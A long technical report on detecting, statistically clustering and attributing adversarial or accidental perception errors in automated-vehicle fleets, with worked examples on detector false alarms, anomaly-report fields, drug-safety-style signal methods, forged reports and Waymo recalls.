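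AD² earned its perfect score only against the three attacks it had trained on, and the attackers did not know about the detector. It raised no false alarms in 1,780 samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of samples). At that rate, a vehicle that made one check per second would raise a false alarm about every ten minutes. Dirt, glare and rain on real streets could push the rate higher than in simulation.

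More important for shared weaknesses, all three attacks that Sahu and colleagues tested corrupt the camera image itself. They did not test a printed sticker, which is a real object. A sticker appears in the right place in every camera and moves smoothly from frame to frame, so a consistency check would find little wrong with it.

The simulations also show that a detector must work almost continuously. The cameras produced 20 frames per second, and attacking only about two of them could cause collisions or other dangerous driving. AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card, so it is probably fast enough.

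Zhang and colleagues report that their system, in which vehicles check each other, detected 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate below 3%, mostly in simulation. Their breakdown by type of attack shows lower detection rates, between 81% and 84% for each of their own attacks. When they also counted perception errors not caused by attacks, the system found at least 80% of false objects but only about 40% of missing ones, mainly because many of the missing objects were beyond the range of the shared maps. With pedestrians in place of vehicles, the false alarm rate rose by about 12 percentage points, because a small mapping error matters more for a small object.

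The team also drove three real cars with lidar through eight scenarios on a test track. The system gave a warning at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. However, the false data in that experiment came from a malicious vehicle, not an object beside the road.

Tests like this one are uncommon. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps, along with a lack of defenses that check whether sensors agree. No published figure shows how often any of these detectors would raise an alarm in a year of ordinary driving.

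### What an anomaly report should contain

An alarm is useful to others only if the vehicle records enough to explain it. A minimal anomaly report needs six fields, each answering a question that someone will ask later.

| Field | What the vehicle records | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the anomaly began and ended | Did the reports begin with an update, a storm or a new object? |
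| Place | Position, lane and direction of travel | Do the reports come from one spot, and which sign is there? |
| Software version | Version of the perception software and of the detector | Do only vehicles with one version report the anomaly? |
| Sensor state | Hardware type, calibration, and warnings of dirt or faults | Is the problem in one vehicle or one batch of parts? |
| Conflicting readings | Each sensor's result before fusion, the map entry and the confidence scores | What was wrong, and which check noticed it? |
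| Short clip | Sensor data from before and after the alarm | Can engineers reproduce the error, and did someone alter the scene? |

The detector's version is easy to forget. If a manufacturer installs a more sensitive detector, reports will increase even if perception has not become worse. An analyst who knew only the perception software's version might wrongly attribute the increase to that software.

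The clip has to begin before the alarm because the cause usually comes first. The vehicle must always keep the last several seconds of data in memory and save them when an alarm occurs. A car at city speed takes only a few seconds to approach a sign, so ten seconds of data would often be enough to capture a misread sign. A driver's override may come later and require a longer clip.

Video compression can also make an error harder to reproduce, because it changes the pixel values on which an adversarial pattern may depend. When engineers replay a compressed clip, the software may read the sign correctly. Saving a few uncompressed frames of the sign would take up more space but give engineers a better chance of reproducing the error.

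The report also needs a code that distinguishes one vehicle from another, though it need not name the owner. Without this code, fifty reports from one car with a cracked lens look the same as one report from each of fifty cars. Even a complete report cannot show how many vehicles passed the same place without trouble, so the manufacturer has to count them separately.

### What manufacturers say they upload

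Volkswagen Group's *Learning from Data*, republished by CleanTechnica (2026), names three events that can trigger an upload from customers' cars in Europe: activation of the emergency braking assistant, full braking by the driver, and a sudden evasive maneuver. The car can then send camera images, sensor detection results, its speed, direction and steering angle, and weather and light conditions. Volkswagen requires the customer's consent and does not collect this data continuously.

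These triggers work well for some perception anomalies but not others. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes hard, the car can record both the scene and the missing detection. But if the software misreads a speed limit sign and the driver calmly corrects the speed, none of the three events occurs.

Tesla describes two kinds of recording. The *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* says that its driverless taxis save a clip when there is a serious event, such as a collision or airbag deployment, or when a rider uses the emergency stop. The clip lasts up to 30 seconds and may include the time and place. The second kind, "fleet learning" recordings, comes from the outside cameras and helps the software learn to recognize lane lines, street signs and traffic lights. Private owners must agree to share these recordings, and the *Customer Privacy Notice* says that they stay anonymous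 unless they result from a collision or airbag deployment.

Fleet learning clips are the more likely of the two to show a misread sign. But the anonymity that protects owners may also prevent an analyst from telling whether many clips came from one car. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* warns that data generated by events such as collisions, software failures and service requests may not capture the entire event.

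A Tesla patent explains how a fleet could search for particular scenes. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, describes a small program, the trigger classifier, which runs beside the driving network in each car. Engineers train it on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of something the network handles badly, such as tunnel exits, and send it to the fleet wirelessly. It then works in four steps:

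1. It reads the numbers from one of the driving network's inner layers instead of analyzing the image from scratch.
2. It computes a score for how likely the scene is to be a tunnel exit.
3. If the score is high enough, it checks other conditions, such as the car's location or whether the driver has recently switched off an automated function. It may also save data no more than once every 30 minutes.
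4. The car uploads the sensor data with details such as place, time of day, vehicle model, speed and steering.

A patent does not prove that Tesla's cars work this way today, but the company used related methods in 2021. According to TechTalks, it built a training dataset using more than 200 triggers to find scenes where its object detection needed work. The triggers included disagreement between cameras and between camera and radar, which are perception anomalies in the strict sense.

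People also review the recordings. Carrier Management (2026) reports that hundreds of Tesla workers in Utah examine clips from cars using the company's driver assistance system and pass problems on to engineers. Waymo (2026) says its Critic program does similar work automatically for both its fleet and simulated driving.

The companies publicly describe event-triggered uploads and large training programs, but not a system specifically for reporting perception anomalies, with the fields needed to compare vehicles. Their internal systems may do more. Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep a submission confidential partly because it may reveal how the company identifies field incidents and learns from vehicle data.

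### Errors that produce no report

The main weakness of all these methods is silent failure, where the detector also misses the perception error. A manufacturer normally installs the same detector in every car, so one input may cause both the perception software and the detector to fail across the whole fleet.

More vehicles help only if their detectors miss errors for different reasons. Suppose that a share $c$ of the inputs that fool the perception software also defeats the detector in every car. For the remaining inputs, each detector misses the error with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ passing vehicles all stay silent is then:

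$$P_{\text{silent}} = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

With $c = 0.05$ and $q = 0.2$, one vehicle fails to report an anomaly 24% of the time. The chance that ten vehicles all fail to report it is about 5%, and it is still about 5% with ten thousand vehicles. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured $c$ for a production fleet.

An attacker would try to make $c$ as large as possible. If the car gave some sign of its alarms, someone who owned the right model could try different patterns until one caused an error without an alarm. Comparing sensors does not rule this out. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports that a simulated attack that gave the camera and lidar matching false signals succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on 400 recorded scenes.

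Silent failures can also occur without an attacker. A trigger that reads the driving network's inner layers, like the one in Karpathy's patent, may miss whatever the network failed to pick up. It also searches only for scenes that engineers have thought of.

A manufacturer can reduce the problem by using signals that do not depend on the shared software, such as stored maps and, in cars that have a driver, human overrides. It can also run different detectors in different cars, so that a pattern tested on one car might still trigger an alarm in another. The patent suggests this is practical, since engineers could replace a trigger classifier without changing the main driving software.

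The manufacturer could also upload a small random sample of clips, whether or not a detector has flagged them. If a thousand cars passed a sign each day and each pass had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being uploaded, the chance of getting at least one clip would be 63% after a day and over 99% after a week. A person or a larger network would still have to compare the clip with the vehicle's list of objects to find the mismatch.

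## How combined reports can show that a weakness belongs to a vehicle model

Silent failures limit what a fleet can report, but the reports that do arrive can still form a pattern. An analyst first checks whether they cluster at one place more than chance would explain, then whether the cluster involves all vehicles or mainly those of one model or software version. Both checks depend on exposure, which is how many times an anomaly could have occurred. For a traffic sign, exposure is the number of times vehicles passed it.

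### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose that vehicle model A sends 52 anomaly reports in a month and vehicle model B sends 17. These totals alone don't show that A's perception is worse. A's cars may have driven more, or they may have a more sensitive detector. Most of A's reports might also come from a single sign.

US crash statistics have the same problem. Under the Standing General Order, companies must report certain crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that they need not report how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive, so the crash counts are not adjusted for fleet size or mileage. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may also report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned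 of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, because it had not designed its data link to send crash information. Similarly, a carmaker may submit no anomaly reports because its cars cannot send them.

Manufacturers have already shared exposure data for research. MITRE (2025), a nonprofit research organization, used mileage pooled from several manufacturers to study driver assistance. Some of the data was sent by the cars and some was collected at dealer visits. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports for automated vehicles. But mileage is too coarse for studying one sign, because two fleets can each drive a million miles and one may pass that sign far more often than the other. A better method is for each car to match its position to the stored map, count the signs it passes, and upload the counts with its software version and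 no images. Adding noise to the counts for privacy would make the smallest ones less reliable.

Another option is to start counting passes when the first report arrives. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026) describes a system for keeping maps up to date. When a vehicle reports a changed sign, the server asks every vehicle that enters the area to upload its own detections, until the map is good enough. Vehicles that read the sign correctly then send data too, which supplies the missing exposure data. The server cannot recover data from passes made before the first report.

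### Sorting reports into clusters

Vehicles report slightly different positions for the same sign, because each misjudges its own location and its distance to the sign. A clustering program has to group the reports that belong together. Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues tested several such programs on a simulated 1.2-kilometer stretch of city road with 33 signs and 50 vehicles. The best one, DBSCAN, groups points that lie close together and ignores stray ones. When it first sorted detections by sign type, it found 29 of the 33 signs and added 2 that did not exist. Without this step, it found 21 and added 5, because cities often mount several signs on one pole. Anomaly reports also need to be sorted by sign type, so that a misread speed limit sign isn't grouped with a missed parking sign below it.

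The simulated map improved quickly from 5 vehicles to about 30, after which extra vehicles mainly refined the signs' positions. However, the simulation gave each vehicle's misread signs a randomly chosen wrong type, so the errors varied and the correct reading won. If thirty cars shared a weakness and all read 35 as 85, the wrong number would look certain, and the server might write it into the map. The analyst should therefore compare vehicle models before merging their readings, because the same mistake in many cars is evidence of a shared weakness.

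Sorting also goes wrong at large scale. Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports from about a billion computers, groups reports that probably have the same cause. According to *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, as many as 37% of the reports from a test version of Office may have been in the wrong group because the system had split reports of the same bug across several groups. As many as 14% of the reports on crashes in the core of Windows may have been grouped with reports of different bugs. Splitting is the greater danger for a vehicle fleet because it can divide the reports of a real weakness into groups too small to notice.

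### How many reports chance would produce

The next step is to estimate how many clusters would appear if every report were a false alarm. All numbers in this example are invented. A fleet makes 1,000,000 passes a day by 50,000 signs, or 20 passes per sign, and sends one false alarm per 10,000 passes. Each sign can then expect $\lambda = 20/10{,}000 = 0.002$ false reports a day. If false alarms occur independently, their number at a sign follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, and the chance of two or more is:

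$$P(N \ge 2) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda^2}{2} = 0.000002$$

Across 50,000 signs, this comes to 0.1 signs a day, so chance alone would produce two reports at the same sign on the same day about once every ten days. Three would occur by chance only about once in 40 years, so they look like strong evidence.

This estimate is too low for real traffic, because some signs stand on busy highways and others on farm roads. Suppose that 500 of the signs receive half of all passes, or 1,000 a day each. Each busy sign then gets an average of 0.1 false reports a day, and the 500 together produce about 2.3 chance pairs daily. The fleet sends as many false alarms as before, but the number of false clusters is more than twenty times higher.

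False alarms also recur at the same places, for example because a shop window reflects a sign every afternoon or the map is out of date. If 50 of the original 50,000 signs have such a problem, and cars raise a false alarm at them in 1% of passes, those signs add only about 10 false alarms to the fleet's usual 100 a day, but they produce nearly one false cluster a day.

The analyst can correct this by calculating a separate expected number for each sign from its own traffic and history. A new sign has no history, so the analyst must use a rate from similar signs. Levi, Allouche and Kontorovich (2017), in *Advanced Analytics for Connected Cars Cyber Security*, used a related idea to detect attacks on vehicles' computer systems. They found that alarm thresholds that adapt to the circumstances work better than fixed ones. A history can also mislead, because an attack that lasts for months will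 gradually look normal.

One faulty vehicle can also produce a cluster of reports, as when one computer sent Microsoft 27,000 error reports during a malware outbreak. An analyst should therefore count the different vehicles that report a sign, or accept at most one report per vehicle per day.

### Attributing a cluster to a vehicle model

Once a cluster stands out, the analyst splits it by vehicle model, because an average over all vehicles can hide a weakness. In the road tests with altered signs, for example, only one of four vehicle models missed a STOP sign. The invented figures below break down the 52 reports from A and the 17 from B.

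| Vehicle model | Passes at the sign | Reports at the sign | Passes at all other signs | Reports at all other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 (10%) | 60,000 | 12 (0.02%) |
| B | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 75,000 | 15 (0.02%) |

At other signs, A and B both send one report per 5,000 passes, so A is not worse in general. The analyst then works out how much the sign raises each vehicle model's rate:

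$$R_A = \frac{40/400}{12/60{,}000} = 500 \qquad R_B = \frac{2/500}{15/75{,}000} = 20 \qquad \frac{R_A}{R_B} = 25$$

The sign probably causes problems for both models, since B's usual rate would give only 0.1 reports in 500 passes. But it raises A's rate 25 times as much as B's, and this extra effect is specific to A.

Dividing by the rate at other signs removes some differences between detectors. If A's detector sent twice as many reports about everything, A would have 80 reports at the sign and 24 elsewhere, and $R_A$ would still be 500. The division does not help if the detectors differ in which anomalies they can detect. If A's detector compares signs with a map and B's does not, a sticker that hides the sign from both vehicles would produce many reports from A and hardly any from B, although B's perception is just as weak. The analyst needs to know which checks each manufacturer's detector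 makes, or compare A and B only on kinds of anomaly that both can detect.

The ratio of 25 is also less exact than it looks. The usual approximation for its uncertainty uses only the four report counts:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{12}+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{15}} \approx 0.82$$

This is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm, and it gives a 95% range from about 5 to 125. Most of the uncertainty comes from B having only two reports. Additional passes by B would narrow the range much more than additional reports from A.

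### Separating the place, the vehicle model and the software version

With many signs, vehicle models and versions, analysts can make all of these comparisons at once with a regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the number of reports:

$$\log \mu_{pmv} = \log E_{pmv} + \alpha + \beta_p + \gamma_m + \delta_v + \theta_{pm} + \phi_{pv} + \psi_{mv}$$

Here $\mu_{pmv}$ is the expected number of reports at place $p$ from vehicle model $m$ with software version $v$, and $E_{pmv}$ is the number of passes. The general level is set by $\alpha$, and $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the separate effects of place, vehicle model and version. The last three terms are interactions, for cases where two factors together have an effect that neither has alone. In the example, with B as the baseline, $e^{\beta}$ is 20 and $e^{\theta}$ is 25, and multiplying them gives A's 500.

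The size of each term suggests where to look:

| Large term | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Place ($\beta$) | The sign or scene troubles every vehicle |
| Vehicle model ($\gamma$) | One type of car reports more everywhere, because of its hardware, software or detector |
| Version ($\delta$) | A release introduced a general error or a more sensitive detector |
| Place and vehicle model ($\theta$) | The scene troubles one type of car, perhaps because of its camera or camera height |
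| Place and version ($\phi$) | The scene triggers a weakness in one release |
| Vehicle model and version ($\psi$) | A release works badly with one type of car |

The regression can separate the effect of vehicle model from that of software version only if some versions run on both models. If every model A vehicle runs one version and every model B vehicle runs another, more reports won't show whether the model or the version matters. The test of three Tesla Model 3s at a row of traffic cones left the same doubt.

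Gradual updates provide the overlap because both software versions are on the road for a time. Suppose half of A's 400 passes used the old version and half the new one, and 3 of the 40 reports came from the old version and 37 from the new. The weakness would then seem to have come with the update. An even split of reports would instead suggest that the weakness lies in A's hardware or in software that the two versions share.

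Other differences between fleets can be mistaken for a weakness. If A is mostly taxis that pass the sign at dusk and B is mostly family cars that pass at noon, glare from the low sun could explain A's reports. The analyst can add light and weather to the regression or compare only passes from the same hour. The second method is easier to explain but leaves less data.

### When reports are few

Most combinations of sign, vehicle model and version will have no reports, and many of the rest will have only one. Ratios based on such small numbers are unreliable. The average sign in the first example has 0.002 expected reports, so a single false alarm there is 500 times the expected number. A's 40 reports are also 500 times the expected number (0.08), but they are far stronger evidence.

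A simple correction adds one-half to both the observed and the expected number. The ratio for the single report falls from 500 to about 3 (1.5 / 0.502 = 2.99), while the ratio for A falls only to about 70. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and more complex versions can fill gaps in the regression by using data from similar signs.

When no reports arrive, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no report in $n$ independent passes is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3, so the highest plausible rate is roughly $3/n$. After 3,000 passes without a report, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. After only 30, it could still be as high as 10%, which is A's rate at the suspicious sign, so an analyst couldn't rule out the weakness in a vehicle model C. The limit applies only to reported anomalies, since silent failures produce no reports.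 Also, 3,000 passes by one commuter's car are weaker evidence than one pass each by 3,000 cars.

### Testing thousands of signs at once

If an analyst tests 50,000 signs, some will look unusual by chance. Statisticians often treat a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. The probability of a single false alarm at an average sign is only 0.2% a day, so each one would count as significant, and the analyst would have about 100 false leads a day.

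The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 50,000 signs, the threshold becomes one in a million. Two reports at an average sign, with a probability of two in a million, would narrowly fail, while three would pass easily. This limits false clusters but makes real ones take longer to detect. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the share of flagged signs that were flagged only by chance. It suits an organization that can accept a few unnecessary inspections.

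A simpler check is to wait for new reports. If the first two reports at a sign were a coincidence, the probability of another report there the next day is 0.2%. If the sign instead has an effect like the one on A, and ten A cars pass it each day, that probability is 65% within one day and 96% within three. Waiting does little harm if the misread sign shows parking hours, but for a stop sign it may be wiser to send someone to check it after the first pair.

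### What drug safety monitoring contributes

Drug regulators have long looked for patterns in reports without knowing exposure. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but these reports contain no information about people who took a drug without any trouble, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out. Analysts therefore measure disproportionality, which means comparing how often a side effect appears among the reports for one drug and among those for other drugs. In *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*, a study of allergy and asthma drugs, the two measures are the proportional reporting ratio and the reporting odds ratio:

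$$PRR = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} \qquad\qquad ROR = \frac{ad}{bc}$$

For the drug of interest, $a$ is the number of reports of the side effect and $b$ is the number of all other reports. For the comparison drugs, these numbers are $c$ and $d$. The study counted a result as a possible signal if there were at least three reports, both ratios were above 2, and the lower ends of their 95% ranges were above 1.

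For vehicles, model A takes the place of the drug and the suspicious sign takes the place of the side effect. With $a=40$, $b=12$, $c=2$ and $d=15$, the PRR is 6.5 and the ROR is 25, which would count as a possible signal. The ROR formula doesn't use pass counts, and it matches the earlier result exactly only because A and B both passed the sign once for every 150 passes elsewhere. If A had passed the sign 4,000 times instead of 400, with the same 40 reports, its rate there would be 1% and the true ratio only 2.5, but the ROR would still be 25. A regulator without pass counts could use disproportionality as a first screen, but would have to check whether one fleet drives past the sign more often.

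The method also reacts slowly, because analysts usually apply it to all reports collected so far. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* presents a separate method for spotting sudden increases in reports in the EU's database. The US Food and Drug Administration had published such a method in 1992, but it needed exposure data, which drug databases lack. A vehicle manufacturer that counts passes has this data.

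In *Improving surveillance for injuries associated with potential motor vehicle safety defects*, Whitfield and Whitfield (2004) applied a Poisson-based test, developed to screen for drug side effects, to fatal crashes involving tires and fires. They concluded that it could have helped prevent a well-known failure to notice a defect. Joseph Carra, who directed NHTSA's statistics center, replied that they had made unwarranted assumptions about the agency's crash data. Whitfield and Whitfield answered that they meant the method only to rank problems for engineers and statisticians to review. It is reasonable to use anomaly reports in the same way.

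Ranking signals helps only if someone then investigates them. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of published disproportionality signals, so doctors and pharmacists could not tell which to take seriously. News coverage, lawsuits and duplicate reports can also distort the numbers, according to *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*. Automatic reports from cars should be less sensitive to publicity. But if a television story makes drivers nervous about a junction, they may brake there more often, and a detector that relies on human overrides will record more anomalies.

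### Studies that look for attacks in fleet data

No published study appears to have used reports from a real fleet to find an adversarial input beside a road. The closest work concerns misbehaving vehicles, attacks on vehicles' internal networks, and computer crashes.

Rosenstatter, Olovsson and Almgren (2021), in *V2C*, designed a system in which vehicles judge one another, because a compromised or faulty vehicle may not notice its own errors. It works in four steps:

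1. Each vehicle gives the vehicles it meets a trust score between 0 and 1, by checking their messages and behavior against its own sensors.
2. A server averages the scores that each vehicle receives, for example once a day.
3. A program watches for changes in the average.
4. If a vehicle's score falls, the server searches its records for a cause, such as a recent update, and looks for the same pattern across the fleet.

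Rosenstatter and colleagues want to catch, among other problems, updates that make cars misread speed limit signs. Nearby cars can detect that an affected car is driving too fast, which could expose some errors that its own detector misses, provided that they do not misread the sign in the same way. The researchers suggest including several manufacturers, which would make a shared misreading less likely.

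They tested parts of the system on a year of simulated scores for one vehicle. For step 3, they compared CUSUM, which adds up small deviations from a target value, with a Bayesian method that needs fewer data points. When the score suddenly dropped by 0.1, the Bayesian method detected the change on the same day and CUSUM detected it five days later. In another test, nine neighbors lowered their scores one by one from day 262. The Bayesian method detected the change on day 265, after three had lowered theirs, and CUSUM detected it on day 275.

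These results show that the calculations can detect a change, but a test on one simulated vehicle cannot show how many false alarms a million real vehicles would cause. The researchers had not yet built a prototype. The score is also calculated per vehicle, not per place, so a car that errs at only one street corner would keep a good average. Finding a weakness like A's would require separate scores for each place and software version.

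Even a detector that is rarely wrong can produce many false alarms across a fleet. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) describes a test of two detectors that monitored the internal network traffic of a prototype car connected to a defense center in the cloud. During eight hours of normal operation, one detector raised seven false alarms, although it was wrong in at most 0.02% of its checks. At that rate, 10,000 cars driving for an hour a day would send about 8,750 false alarms daily. The other detector monitored the same traffic from a different point and raised none, so requiring both to agree would have removed all seven. The researchers also found no fleet data with known attacks for testing a detection program, so they had to simulate some.

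Vehicle manufacturers already run security operations centers that collect warnings from their cars. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) describes how such a center could monitor diagnostic commands, which workshops use to test and reprogram a car. Since a few commands fail in normal use, the system raises an alert only when failures exceed a set number within a certain time. The center can detect some attacks only by comparing the car's logs with other records, such as the car's maintenance plan. For misread signs, it could compare the cars' reports with a city's list of roadworks and recently replaced signs.

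Investigators have found attacks by studying crash reports from computers. Many attempts to exploit a flaw in a program only crash it, and Windows then sends a report. Virus Bulletin's *Windows Error Reporting used to discover new attacks* (2014) describes how the security company Websense searched such reports for failed attempts to exploit a known flaw in Internet Explorer and found several new targeted attacks, including one on a mobile network operator. An adversarial sign that fools few cars might likewise leave traces in the others, such as a reading that switches back and forth before it settles. But Websense knew what a failed attempt looked like, and analysts of road signs will often have no such example.

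### Forged reports

Anyone who can send false reports can create a cluster of reports where there is no problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, showed this on Waze, a navigation app that collects traffic data from its users' phones. They wrote software that imitated phones in moving cars. On roads without other users, one simulated slow car was enough to make Waze show a traffic jam. In another test, three simulated slow cars kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes, even though two simulated honest drivers passed at normal speed every ten minutes. An attacker could also simulate many cars, because one simple script could register 1,000 accounts in a day.

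A car manufacturer can defend itself better than a phone app can, by building a secret key into each car and accepting only reports signed with a valid key. This would exclude imaginary cars but would not stop an owner who tampers with a real one. The Waze researchers propose a further check, in which devices create a joint record when they physically meet. Imaginary cars cannot meet real ones, so they form a separate group connected to the rest only through the attacker's own devices. The researchers tested this check in large simulations.

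Forgers can also hide a weakness by inventing passes at which nothing went wrong. If someone added 3,600 false passes by A to the earlier example, A's rate at the sign would fall from 10% to 1%, and the ratio of A's rate to B's would fall from 25 to 2.5. Pass counts therefore need the same protection as anomaly reports.

Rosenstatter and colleagues calculated how dishonest reporters could affect a trust score. In their example, honest vehicles give a score of 0.9 and dishonest ones 0.2. If a fifth of the reporters are dishonest, the average falls to 0.76. This drop is larger than the sudden one that triggered both of their detection methods, so a dishonest minority could prompt an investigation of an innocent vehicle. The researchers also tried a formula for combining evidence from unreliable observers. Its result was complete trust until nearly half of the reporters were dishonest, and distrust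 once they were the majority. They preferred the average because the formula hid too much of the disagreement, but neither method works if most reporters are dishonest.

### Why a cluster does not identify an attacker

Even with honest reports and careful statistics, a cluster shows only that many vehicles met a common cause. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* describes two surges of crash reports from 2007. In February, reports from one group of computers climbed from zero to almost 1.2 million a day because of malware. The other surge came from computers with one type of processor and was caused by a hardware fault that the manufacturer had already documented without realizing how often it occurred. Both surges fell sharply within days of a fix. Engineers had to examine what had failed to learn whether the cause was malicious or accidental.

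The same system once traced a large group of crashes to another company's driver program. The program was on 96% of the affected computers, a far higher share than among all computers, and the company found a bug in it. The evidence was as lopsided as the 25-fold ratio for vehicle model A, even though no attack was involved.

At A's sign, the cause could be a sticker designed to fool A's software, a new electronic sign that flickers in A's cameras, a branch that hides the number at A's camera height, or an outdated map that only A's manufacturer uses. The date of the first report can help distinguish these causes, particularly if it matches an update or a city work order. But the ratio of 25 doesn't show whether anyone meant to fool the software, because it would be the same if a local band had put the sticker there to advertise a concert.

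## From a cluster of reports to a confirmed and repaired weakness

A cluster like vehicle model A's, where 40 of 400 passes by the sign produced a report, gives the manufacturer a place and a software version to examine. Engineers still have to find out what the cars misread, reproduce the error, and check that a repair ends it. The cars keep passing the sign during this work, so the manufacturer may first have to route them around it.

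### Inspecting the site and replaying the scene

An investigator should visit the sign before anyone cleans it. A photograph taken from the height of A's camera, at the hour when most reports came in, can show glare or a branch that a person standing on the pavement would overlook. If the sign carries a sticker, the investigator should photograph it in place and then keep the original, because a copy with a slightly different color or size may change how the software reads the sign.

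In a replay, engineers feed the sensor data from an anomaly report into a laboratory copy of the perception software, starting with the version the car was running. If the misreading returns, they change one thing at a time.

| Change | What it suggests if the misreading stops |
|---|---|
| Run an earlier software version | An update introduced the weakness |
| Run a newer version | The newer version may already contain a repair |
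| Paint over the sticker in the recorded images | The sticker contributes to the error |
| Use a recording from another type of car with the same software | The camera or its height matters |

If replaying the clip on the original software version doesn't reproduce the misreading, the clip may have lost detail in compression, or something else may have caused the error, such as an overloaded computer that skipped some images. Engineers should also replay passes in which the cars read the sign correctly, because comparing them with the failures may show that the error occurs only in low sun or from one lane.

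A replay can't show where the car would have gone if the software had read the sign correctly. To find out, engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator and run a closed-loop test. But a simulated sticker may lack the fine detail that an adversarial pattern depends on.

On a test track, engineers can use the real sign and vary the speed, distance and light. They need enough runs. If the software misreads the sign in 10% of passes, three runs will all go well 73% of the time. The number of runs $n$ that gives a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once is:

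$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} \approx 28.4$$

That means 29 runs. Far fewer are enough if the 10% is an average over conditions and the replays have already shown that the error occurs almost every time in low sun.

### Attack or accident

Engineers can test whether a sticker's exact pattern matters by replacing it with stickers of the same size and colors but with the pattern shuffled. If the original fools the software in most runs and dozens of shuffled copies never do, someone may have designed it to do so. An advertisement that happens to cover part of a digit should cause about as many misreadings whatever is printed on it. The test isn't conclusive, because a pattern that wasn't designed to fool the software can still resemble something the network has learned. Stronger evidence would be the same pattern on a second sign, a match with a published attack, or a video of the person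 who put the sticker there.

The software needs repair in either case. After an attack, engineers should also test the repaired version against new patterns designed to defeat it, because an attacker, unlike a branch, can adapt to the new software.

### Checking that the repair worked

After the update, the analyst watches the rate of reports at the sign. If A's cars pass the sign 300 times without a report, the rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. Those 300 passes would take about three weeks.

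A lower rate of reports is convincing only if nothing else has changed. Even if the new software were no better, the reports would stop if the city removed the sticker on the day of the update, if the manufacturer routed its cars away from the sign, or if the update made the anomaly detector less sensitive. Replaying the old clips through the new version and repeating the track test can help separate these explanations.

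### When an error becomes a safety defect

In the US, perception errors fall under the general federal vehicle safety statute, which covers defects in a vehicle's performance as well as in its parts. A defect concerns safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents or injuries. A manufacturer that finds such a defect must notify NHTSA and remedy it, and NHTSA can order a recall after its own investigation. Because the statute sets no minimum number of crashes, missing a stop sign could qualify before anyone is hurt, though misreading a parking sign rarely would.

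A software update counts as a recall when it remedies a safety defect, even if the car never visits a workshop. The manufacturer may already have finished the update when it files the recall. After a series of school bus incidents, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by email whether it had a software fix and planned to file a recall for it.

The office usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and, if the concern persists, upgrades it to an engineering analysis. It can also open a recall query to check whether an earlier remedy was adequate.

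### One pickup truck, two collisions

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix came up behind a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backward. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. The taxi hit the pickup, and the tow truck drove on. Several minutes later, a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

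The software had apparently detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly. The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* reported that Waymo attributed the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Unlike most vehicles, the pickup was not traveling roughly in the direction it pointed.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA four days later, began updating its 444 vehicles on December 20, and finished on January 12. Its safety board did not decide on a recall until February 7, after several more discussions with the agency.

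A program that groups reports by place might not have connected the two collisions, because their cause was moving through the city. The collisions were also only minutes apart, so engineers had no time to replay anything. To protect the second taxi, the system would have had to warn nearby cars automatically after a single report, and that policy would produce many unnecessary warnings.

### Waymo's later recalls

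The table compares this case with Waymo's later recalls. It counts the events that Waymo or news reports linked to each recall, and measures repair time from the first known event until every affected vehicle had the new software.

| Problem | Vehicles | Who noticed first | Events | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup (2023) | 444 | Waymo | 2 collisions | 32 days |
| Utility pole (2024) | 672 | Waymo | 1 collision | 16 days, including a map update |
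| Gates and chains (2022–2024) | 1,212 | Waymo, by its own account | 16 collisions | Almost 25 months |
| School buses (2025) | 3,067 | Unclear | At least 12 police citations | 56 days, but incidents continued |
| Flooded road (April 2026) | 3,791 | Waymo | 1, without a reported collision | Restrictions the same day, with no final remedy at filing |
| Freeway construction zones (April–May 2026) | 3,871 | Not stated | At least 13 entries | 79 days, but incidents continued |
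| Closed freeway lanes (October–November 2026) | 4,488 | Not stated | 11 incidents | No final remedy by November 30 |
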